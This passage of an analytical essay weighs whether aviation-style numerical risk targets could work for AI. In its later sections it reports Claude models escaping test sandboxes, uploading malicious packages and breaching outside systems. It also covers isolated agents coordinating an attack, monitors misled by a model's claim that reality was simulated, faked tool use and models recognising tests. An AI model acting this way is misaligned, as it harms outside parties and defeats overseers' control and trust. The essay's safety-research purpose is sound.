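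The FAA attributes the safety record to fail-safe design together with qualitative and numerical guidance. The two 737 MAX crashes support the fail-safe part of this explanation, because they happened after a classification error exempted MCAS, a flight-control function, from the rule against catastrophic single failures. They provide little support for the numerical part, because MCAS could have met its numerical limit and still have been lethal.

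John Downer, a social scientist who studies technological risk, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can establish such extreme reliability in advance, by tests or by calculation. In his view, airliners became reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly and learned from accidents over decades of service. Long experience with similar aircraft exposed errors that analysis had missed.

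What followed the four cases fits this account. Boeing redesigned the 787 battery installation and MCAS, Airbus changed how the A330 processes angle-of-attack data, and mechanics removed the vulnerable A320 software. After the Qantas accident, Airbus reviewed how the A330 and A340 handled other measurements and found further limitations, none of which it considered significant. Lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners, and they performed far worse than predicted.

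Slow change is less convincing as an explanation on its own. The MAX was derived from a 1960s aircraft, and its family's long record did not reveal the danger of MCAS. Downer could answer that MCAS was new, but almost every design contains something new, so it is easy to find a change to blame after an accident. The theory needs a way to identify beforehand which changes are small enough to be safe.

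The introduction of fly-by-wire controls is also hard to reconcile with it, because this was a large change, yet the generation of aircraft that introduced it has the lowest fatal accident rate. Other improvements may explain part of that. The change was also less abrupt than it looks. According to the ATSB, Airbus and its predecessors had increased their use of digital flight-control computers gradually over several decades.

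Learning from accidents better explains why an aircraft type becomes safer with age than why a new type is safe on its first day. Manufacturers can carry lessons over from earlier aircraft, but engineers still have to work out which ones apply to the new design. They do this partly in the safety analysis, so Downer's explanation and the FAA's partly overlap.

R. W. Howard, a retired avionics engineer, took a third position in *Breaking through the 10^6 barrier* (1992). He observed that the fatal accident rate of large jets had been nearly level for more than 15 years. With more aircraft flying, the number of accidents would grow unless the rate fell. He doubted that normal evolution would lower the rate enough, and called for planned improvements guided by statistical safety assessment. He wanted the targets to cover the whole air transport system, including air traffic control and airline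 operations, so that its parts were not assessed in isolation.

The plateau has since ended, partly because engineers introduced terrain warnings and better displays to prevent a particular kind of accident. This fits both Howard's call for planned improvement and Downer's emphasis on learning from accidents. It is weaker evidence that the improvements had to come from statistical targets, because people can identify a problem from a series of accidents without calculating an acceptable rate. It also provides little evidence about the 10^-9 limit, which does not cover that kind of accident.

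This evidence suggests that fail-safe design and correction after failures explain the safety record better than the numerical limit does. The limit may still have contributed by helping designers decide how much redundancy they needed. Comparing predicted and observed rates for less severe failure conditions would help to show how much it contributed. Major conditions, at least, can occur often enough in a large fleet for engineers to count them and check how often the original calculations were right.

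In 2006, Bond proposed a system for doing this, which would use a shared database to recheck each safety analysis throughout an aircraft's life. If most predictions proved accurate, the FAA would have a better case for crediting its numerical guidance. If they were often wrong by a factor of a hundred while catastrophes remained rare, something other than the calculations would deserve most of the credit. Even accurate predictions for common failure conditions would leave some doubt about the catastrophic ones, where a single cause missing from the fault tree can be more likely than all the causes in it combined.

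## Numerical safety targets proposed for AI

The figure of 10^-9 per hour also appears in standards and proposals for other machines, including driverless cars. For general-purpose AI, one researcher has proposed yearly limits on the risk of human extinction. Others have proposed ways to calculate or guarantee a probability without saying how low it should be.

### Industrial machinery and driverless cars

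IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in parts in 1998 and 2000, covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, such as automatic shutdowns. It grades each safety function on four "safety integrity levels". At level 4, the highest, a function that works continuously or acts more than once a year must have a dangerous failure rate below 10^-8 per hour, and the band extends down to 10^-9. A level 4 function that acts once a year or less must fail fewer than 1 in 10,000 times when called on. As in aviation, a low calculated failure rate is not enough, and designers must also meet requirements on design quality and redundancy.

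In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared these levels with those of other industries to give AI designers a sense of scale. His table puts the top level of ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics, at about 10^-8 per hour and Level A aircraft software at 10^-9. For the aircraft figure, he treats an assurance level as a failure rate, which he admits does the standards "a disservice".

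His arithmetic is still useful. An image classifier that handles ten images a second must classify 99.999997 per cent of them correctly to make only one mistake in 1,000 hours, the loosest limit in aviation. To meet the target of 10^-9 per hour, it could misclassify only about 3 images in 100 trillion. A real system could tolerate more errors, because one misclassified image does not necessarily cause an accident.

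Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving systems, proposed 10^-9 for the driving itself. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, pointed out that ISO 26262 deals with broken hardware and software bugs, whereas a car in perfect working order can still crash because it makes a bad decision. They took the American fatality rate for human drivers and divided it by a thousand:

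10^-6 per hour of driving ÷ 1,000 = 10^-9 per hour of driving

The factor of a thousand is an assumption about what society would accept from a machine. A footnote cites aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags as inspiration, and describes 10^-9 as the probability that a wing spontaneously detaches in mid-air. This description is wrong, because the aviation figure does not cover the strength of wings.

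Mobileye's target covers every fatality from the car's driving, while aviation allows 10^-9 per flight hour for each of perhaps a hundred failure conditions. Mobileye's total, divided among a hundred conditions, would allow 10^-11 for each. The jets in Boeing's 2025 count had about four fatal accidents per hundred million flight hours, so a car that met Mobileye's 2017 target would have fatal accidents about a fortieth as often per hour as those jets.

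Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that testing the target would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. They said that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again. For 95 per cent confidence, the car would need to drive about 90 billion miles without a fatality.

They proposed to avoid this test by separating the car's perception from its decisions. They expected to need only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to test perception, because the car would have independent sensing systems. Suppose each of two systems misses a critical object in one hour out of 32,000. If the misses are independent, both systems will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and engineers can check each system's rate with 96,000 hours of data that contain no misses. This smaller data requirement depends on independence,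 as it does for redundant channels in an aircraft, and the sensing systems may not fail independently, since heavy rain that obscures a camera's view may also degrade a laser sensor.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of mathematical rules for a self-driving car's decisions. A car that follows them should never cause an accident, although other drivers may still hit it. The decision-making part of the system has no permitted failure rate. The calculation assumes that it works, as an aircraft fault tree does for software.

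Mobileye has since stated a much less demanding minimum. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the average time between failures to be at least as long as in human driving statistics. It also requires eliminating "unreasonable risk", because those statistics include drunk and careless drivers and a self-driving car should not be allowed the same excuses. On its methodology page, Mobileye calls human-level performance a "starting point" and leaves regulators to define what counts as a failure and how often failures are acceptable. It argues that regulators have to balance safety against usefulness, since the safest car on a street lined with parked vehicles would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic.

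If the failures are fatal ones, the new minimum permits a thousand times as many as the 2017 target, but a fleet could test whether it meets the minimum. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher than one fatality per million hours, the fleet would need to drive three million hours, or 90 million miles, without a fatality.

### Russell's limit on extinction risk

Mobileye could start from the record of human drivers, but no such record exists for human extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, therefore started from the risk of a nuclear meltdown. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasoned that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown per year, it should accept only a one-in-100-million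 to one-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

Russell gave a different justification in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said the risk from AI should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar events, and put the acceptable level close to 1 in 100 million per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

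An AI risk limit based on nuclear safety depends heavily on which nuclear figure it starts from. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit of 10^-4 per year for damage to a reactor's core, a thousand times looser than Russell's figure for a meltdown. Core damage and a meltdown are not quite the same event, but making the 10^-4 limit 10 to 100 times stricter, as Russell does with his figure, would allow an extinction risk of 10^-5 to 10^-6 per year.

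Russell also makes a judgement in setting the acceptable risk of extinction only ten to a hundred times lower than that of a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people. With about eight billion people alive, a risk of 10^-8 per year amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. That looks strict compared with the number of road deaths people tolerate, but less so to someone who also counts the future generations who would never live.

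Russell concluded in the interview that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article mentions estimates of catastrophic harm from company leaders: 25 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 20 per cent from Musk and 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai. It gives no time period for them, so they are not directly comparable with a yearly limit. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 10^-3 per year, which is 100,000 times Russell's limit of 10^-8 per year and so consistent with his ratio. Spread over a decade, the same risk would be a million times the limit. It would have to be spread over ten million years to meet the limit.

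The executives' figures are guesses, and Russell does not treat them as measurements. He testified that putting a percentage on the risk is very difficult because nobody understands how the systems work. Nothing the experts have said gives reason to think the risk is anywhere near as low as 1 in 100 million. In *Stuart Russell statement*, which Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, he wrote that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which would resemble aviation's severity classes.

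Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety announces a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The analogy conveys why such estimates alarm people, but its figure is for a whole generation of aircraft, not per hour. Russell's 10^-8 per year is about 10^-12 per hour, nearly 900 times stricter than the aviation limit. It also covers all the AI in the world, whereas the aviation limit covers one failure condition on one aircraft.

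### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build it. He wants them to follow the example of Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the first nuclear test after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark and three of his students coined the term "Compton constant" for the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control.

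The constant is an estimate of risk, with no maximum acceptable value. A company could report 90 per cent, which is Tegmark's own estimate according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, and still meet the definition. He expects the benefit to come from publicity, because results from several companies using an agreed method would create political pressure for safety measures.

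Engels, Tegmark and colleagues took a first step towards such a calculation. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker "Guard" model and a stronger "Houdini" model that tries to defeat it. They had language models play four games: a debate before a judge, a search for flaws hidden in code, the party game Mafia, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability.

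They then calculated what would happen if people used a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, used that one to oversee the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of ten steps has a 99 per cent chance of success, the whole chain has about a 90 per cent chance. The researchers looked for the best number of steps to bridge a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the weaker of two chess players could expect about one point from every 11 games.

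| Game | Probability that oversight succeeds | Probability that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | 90.6% |

In the escape game, the models only described what they would do, and a third model decided what happened, so these figures are not estimates of how often a real AI would escape. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape differs greatly from carrying one out. The experiment is more useful for comparing kinds of oversight. In debate, for example, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters gained no advantage, so debate may remain effective as models improve.

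The paper also shows how easily safety figures change when one field borrows them from another. It gives the American requirement for aircraft as a fatality rate below 10^-5 per hour. In the FAA's guidance for airliners, 10^-5 is the limit for a major failure condition, not a fatality rate. Jets in 2025 had fatal accidents at less than a hundredth of that rate.

### Guarantees relative to a model

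In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), Russell, Tegmark and 15 other researchers propose replacing estimates with guarantees. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in an advanced AI system, because testers may miss a dangerous behaviour, and a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

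Their alternative has three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier checks the system against both. The strongest result would be a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker one would be a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. Where neither is possible, they would accept an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

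They propose no numerical limit and want society to choose the permitted risk by collective deliberation, perhaps as a "societal risk curve" that sets how many harmful events of each size may occur per year. Such a curve would avoid aviation's practice of applying one limit to catastrophes of every size.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a historical precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers developed better theory. This is a good argument for theory over trial and error, but bridge engineers had well-defined loads and materials. A specification for general-purpose AI would need a formal definition of harm, which the researchers admit is hard to write.

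A guarantee also holds only relative to the world model. If the model omits a way for the AI to cause harm, the system can be dangerous even if the proof is correct, just as an aircraft can fail from a cause missing from its fault tree. The researchers want the model to cover all relevant future effects and to err on the side of caution where possible. Such a model would be a stronger safeguard than anything in an ordinary fault tree, but nobody has built one for a system that talks to millions of people.

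Partial guarantees may come sooner. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research topic and notes that the guarantees could apply to only some of a system's modules. One suggestion is to have an AI write what it has learned as conventional code that engineers can verify. This would work for steering a rocket but probably not for recognising a face.

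### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The most detailed study of whether AI companies should adopt numerical limits recommends them, with reservations, and proposes no number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, are concerned with the most capable general-purpose systems. They compare three kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | Example | Suggested use |
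|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations in training | First filter for closer scrutiny |
| Capability threshold | The model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon | Main trigger for safety measures |
| Risk threshold | The probability of a given amount of damage may rise by at most so many percentage points | Basis for setting capability thresholds |

In a study published in June 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies based on capability thresholds at the time. OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do. Anthropic's third safety level, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, applied to systems that "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, but did not quantify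 "substantially". At a summit in Seoul earlier that year, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them base these on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures.

Laws at the time did not set a probability either. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires safety measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Regulators can easily check how much computation was used, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a model might do.

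Koessler and colleagues cite as precedents the FAA's limit of 10^-9 per flight hour and a British nuclear scheme with two limits. In that scheme, a risk of death to a member of the public above 10^-4 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10^-6 is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A two-limit scheme might suit AI better than a single limit, because a company whose estimate fell between the two would have to keep reducing the risk.

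Other industries do not provide an obvious number to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year, a 100,000-fold range. Maritime regulators borrowed from aviation by estimating its benefit per death risked, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

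Whoever sets a numerical target also has to decide which risks and what time period it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million, which left the total almost unchanged. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for all deaths or separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A one-year limit would fit a company's planning cycle but could exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

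For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the size of the increase depends on the baseline. If each company compares its model with what competitors already offer or are about to release, every company can report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing.

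The proposals differ in almost every respect:

| Proposal | Number | Harm it counts | Source of the number | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 per hour | Dangerous failure of one safety function | The standard's own scale | Calculated failure rates, redundancy and design rules |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 10^-9 per hour of driving | Fatality | Human rate divided by 1,000 | Recorded sensor data and formal driving rules |
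| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | At least as good as human drivers | Failure of the self-driving system | Human statistics | Time between failures, plus no unreasonable risk |
| Russell | 10^-8 to 10^-9 per year | Human extinction | Comparison with meltdowns and asteroids | Rigorous demonstration by the developer |
| Compton constant | No limit | Loss of control of a superintelligence | None | Calculation by each company |
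| Dalrymple and colleagues | No figure | Breach of a safety specification | Collective deliberation | Proof or upper limit, relative to a world model |
| Koessler and colleagues | No figure | For regulators or companies to define | Weighing of harms, benefits and costs | Risk models and expert judgement |

### The case for and against numbers

A company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it writes down a figure. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a number in advance makes this choice explicit and makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. A number also lets people compare different dangers. Without one, a company might set its capability threshold for cyberattacks at a much higher level of risk than its threshold for biological weapons without anyone noticing. With a common unit, such as expected deaths, it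 could see the difference and divide its safety budget accordingly. A numerical limit also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

The main objection to these targets is that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. There are few past incidents to learn from, and knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Estimates therefore depend on expert judgement. The hardest risks to estimate are rare disasters and dangers nobody has thought of, which are the ones a very low limit is supposed to control.

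Even a careful calculation can look more precise than it is. Koessler and colleagues suggest estimating the risk of a biological attack by having separate experts judge the stages, from the idea through acquiring the agent to releasing it, so that no single expert can steer the result. But if there are five stages and each expert's estimate is too low by a factor of two, multiplying the estimates gives a risk that is too low by a factor of 32.

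If a company uses the same model of an attack to compare two safeguards, a mistake about the number of attackers affects both results equally, and the ranking may still be right. The same mistake matters much more when the company has to decide whether the remaining risk is below a fixed limit. Risk estimates are therefore more useful for choosing between safeguards than for certifying that a system is safe enough.

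A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Bond described aviation suppliers adjusting reliability figures to win contracts. Those suppliers were estimating the failure rates of physical parts, and an AI company has far more room to choose convenient assumptions. Regulators could check the company's estimates or require outside assessors, but they would need enough expertise to make their own estimates.

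Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem, because a company can test whether a model solves a particular set of tasks. But they don't measure how likely harm is once a model can solve those tasks. That depends on who has access to the model, how many of those people want to cause harm, and how well society can defend itself. A capability threshold may therefore be too strict or too lax, and a company needs at least a rough estimate of risk to tell which.

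As an alternative, Lohn considers licensing AI as if it were a human operator. Pilots and nuclear plant operators pass examinations, work a minimum number of supervised hours and can lose their licences, but nobody assigns them a failure rate. He does not expect this to work for AI soon. Human operators differ, so they are unlikely to all share the same weakness, whereas every copy of an AI system has the same flaws.

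Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and as one of several considerations when a company decides whether to release a model. They would give the estimates more weight if estimation methods improved. In the meantime, exceeding a limit could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. The company would then have less to gain from an artificially low estimate, because a higher one would lead to a review rather than automatically block the release.

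## Applying the aviation derivation to AI

None of these proposals follows the British method, which derived 10^-9 from an accident rate, the share of accidents caused by aircraft systems, and a number of failure conditions. That method can't be applied to AI because it starts from an accident rate, and there is none for AI.

### The accident record and the share due to AI

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these targets concern, but the record is short, at four years if counted from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe give a 95 per cent upper bound of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 catastrophes per year. Supporting a limit of 10^-4 per year in the same way would take 30,000 years without one.

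The British policy of making new designs no worse than old ones doesn't help either. It was defensible because passengers already accepted the existing risk. For AI, a regulator would have to choose a tolerable risk outright, as Russell did when he compared extinction with a nuclear meltdown.

Even with a record, investigators would struggle to decide which catastrophes AI had caused. If terrorists make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, how much the chatbot contributed depends on what they could have done without it. Accidents are just as hard to attribute. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and the company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Within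 weeks, it changed its view of how far the models were at fault. Its later alignment assessment, which added a fourth incident, concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

### A list of failure conditions

Engineers can list an airliner's failure conditions because they know what its systems are for, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of functions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried within six months of signing up.

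The break-ins happened under conditions the testers had not planned for. Each exercise gave a Claude model a fictional target and a secret to retrieve from it, and the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 got online anyway and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate the incidents in its pre-release testing. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

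Other developers had similar surprises. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during testing (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The UK AI Security Institute found harmful behaviour by both OpenAI and Anthropic models in its tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*). Misconfiguration cannot explain every case, because the institute's testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

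Apportionment only works if each condition is specific enough for a team to analyse and control. Any tester could have written down "the model enters outside systems without permission" years earlier, and a list of very broad conditions like that might even be complete. But Anthropic's list had a gap at the level of detail that apportionment needs.

Lists of possible failures for airliners have gaps too, as the 787's batteries showed. The problem is worse for AI because each new model can introduce new kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes "calculator hacking", a behaviour introduced with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

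### An illustrative budget

A regulator could ignore these gaps and put in assumed numbers. Suppose society tolerates a risk of 10^-4 per year from all AI catastrophes combined, and that ten developers each have twenty catastrophic failure conditions:

10^-4 per year ÷ 10 developers ÷ 20 conditions = 5 × 10^-7 per condition per year

If each developer's models handle 10^12 interactions a year, the limit for each condition is:

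5 × 10^-7 per year ÷ 10^12 interactions per year = 5 × 10^-19 per interaction

These inputs are for illustration only, though the number of interactions is realistic for the largest developer. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or about 0.9 × 10^12 a year, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still gives this as OpenAI's latest official figure, but current traffic is probably higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and a year later OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI found that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up.

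Copying the aviation number directly would allow each failure condition to occur once per billion messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is two or three times a day, or about 900 times a year. Twenty such conditions would produce fifty events a day. That rate might be acceptable for rude answers, but not for failures that meet aviation's definition of catastrophic.

The budget's limit is two billion times lower than aviation's. A factor of about 13,000 comes from exposure, since the budget covers 10^12 interactions, compared with the 78.3 million hours that jets flew in 2025. The remaining factor of about 160,000 comes from tolerating far less risk per year. At 2025 flying levels, the British total of 10^-7 per flight hour would permit about eight catastrophes a year, whereas this budget permits one in 10,000 years.

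### Messages, tokens and hours of work

The choice of unit also changes what 10^-9 means. Language models process text in tokens, short pieces of words. OpenAI (2025) reported that its interface for software developers handled 6 billion tokens a minute.

| Unit of exposure | Amount | Expected events at 10^-9 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Jet flight hour, 2025 | 78.3 million a year | One in 13 years |
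| ChatGPT message, 2025 | 2.5 billion a day | 2.5 a day |
| Token on OpenAI's developer platform, 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 6 a minute |

The unit for a failure rate should track the risk, which is why Boeing prefers departures to flight hours. Messages are a poor unit for AI agents, because one message may ask for a recipe and another may start a long series of actions on other people's computers. The runs that led to Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Hours of unsupervised work, or actions that affect outside systems, would probably track the risk better.

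The incidents also show how much a rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic found the first three, which comprised six runs, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven such runs in total, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 2,900 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from activities that offered little opportunity for a break-in. A developer could therefore lower its reported rate by counting more harmless activity.

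For the worst catastrophes, a limit per year is easier to defend than a limit per interaction. Airline passengers care about the risk of each flight, and regulators have let the total number of accidents grow with traffic. People exposed to an AI catastrophe may not be users, and their risk depends on the total across all interactions. If usage grows tenfold, each interaction must become ten times safer to stay within a yearly limit. Some risks also have no natural rate per interaction. For example, the danger from stolen model weights does not depend on how many questions the model's customers ask.

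### Copies with the same weights

Dividing a yearly budget among developers and conditions does not require catastrophes to be independent, because the chance that at least one occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Independence matters when engineers multiply probabilities or treat each interaction as a separate draw.

All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they share its flaws. In one of the Anthropic incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. Copies can also influence one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took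 part in the attack.

Shared weights undermine the last step of the illustrative budget, which divides the yearly risk by the number of messages. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model's training has left a flaw that will cause a catastrophe within a year. The yearly risk is then 10^-4 whether the model handles a million messages or a trillion. Dividing by 10^12 gives 10^-16 per message, but no message carries that risk, because the model either has no such flaw or has one that will cause a catastrophe within the year.

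To meet the yearly limit of 5 × 10^-7 for a flaw like this, assessors would have to be 99.99995 per cent sure that the flaw is absent. Rushby and colleagues used 90 and 99 per cent in their examples of confidence that aircraft software is fault-free, even though assessors of that software can read the requirements and trace them to the code.

A second model that monitors the first provides some redundancy, but its errors may coincide with the first model's. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one run out of 10,000 and a monitor misses one attempt in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an attempt gets through once in 10 million runs.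 If the argument that misled the model also misleads the monitor half the time, an attempt gets through once in 20,000 runs, 500 times as often.

Different kinds of monitor work better together, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Of the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth, one set of classifiers would have blocked all three and another would have blocked two. But we cannot tell from a few known incidents how often all the layers would fail together.

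### Severity and changing conditions

Aviation can give every catastrophic condition the same probability limit because even the worst crash kills a limited number of people. An AI catastrophe might kill a few people or, in the cases Russell worries about, everyone. A single limit would be far too strict for the smallest catastrophes or far too loose for the largest. If the first catastrophe were large enough, developers also could not rely on learning from it, as aircraft manufacturers have learned from crashes.

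*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests 10^-12 for existential risks, a thousandth of the aviation figure. If this is an hourly rate, it is close to Russell's limit of 10^-8 per year. The target is stricter because the harm is greater, but setting it does not provide a way to show that a system meets it.

Operating conditions also change faster for AI, because attackers keep trying prompts until one works and then share it, whereas gusts don't adapt to a wing's weaknesses. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures, therefore models users as a fleet with a small fraction of adversaries. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an adversary who succeeds once in 1,000 messages, while ordinary users trigger the same failure once in a billion messages. The overall rate is about 10^-7 per message, a hundred times the rate for ordinary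 users. Doubling the number of adversaries would roughly double the failure rate without any change to the model.

Ordinary use of a model also changes over time. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour across four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The median variation in misbehaviour rates during a single model's service was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI updating the model's instructions rather than from changes in use. Even so, a rate measured in one month may not hold in the next.

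### What daily use can measure

AI developers can accumulate trials much faster than aircraft manufacturers can. Three billion trials without a failure would support an upper limit of 10^-9 on the failure rate per trial, at 95 per cent confidence, and ChatGPT receives three billion messages in about 29 hours. Developers can therefore measure rare failures in use, provided that they can detect them and tolerate a few.

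Detection is hard because real events are so rare. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, it will raise 250,000 false alarms a day, compared with two or three real events. Anthropic used a first scan to reduce its 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The count would exclude any incident that the first scan missed.

A developer cannot use heavy traffic to measure the rate of catastrophes, because that would mean releasing a model and waiting to see how many people it kills. Even if a developer could do this, confirming the illustrative limit of 5 × 10^-19 per interaction would require 6 × 10^18 interactions without a catastrophe, which would take six million years at 10^12 interactions a year.

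Developers therefore need to predict behaviour before release. Williams and colleagues did this by taking real conversations with an existing model, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Automatic graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the predicted rates with those after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

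Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst prediction for that model was for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the live service, which they may be able to fix.

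They cannot fix the sample size so easily. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, but new abilities could create dangers that no old conversation brings out.

Unlike generators and relays, a language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour. It identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests, but labelled only 5.38 per cent of real conversations that way. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. The experiment did not show that the model acts differently when it recognises a test, but because it might, good results on recognisable tests are poor evidence of how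 it behaves elsewhere.

During the break-ins, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

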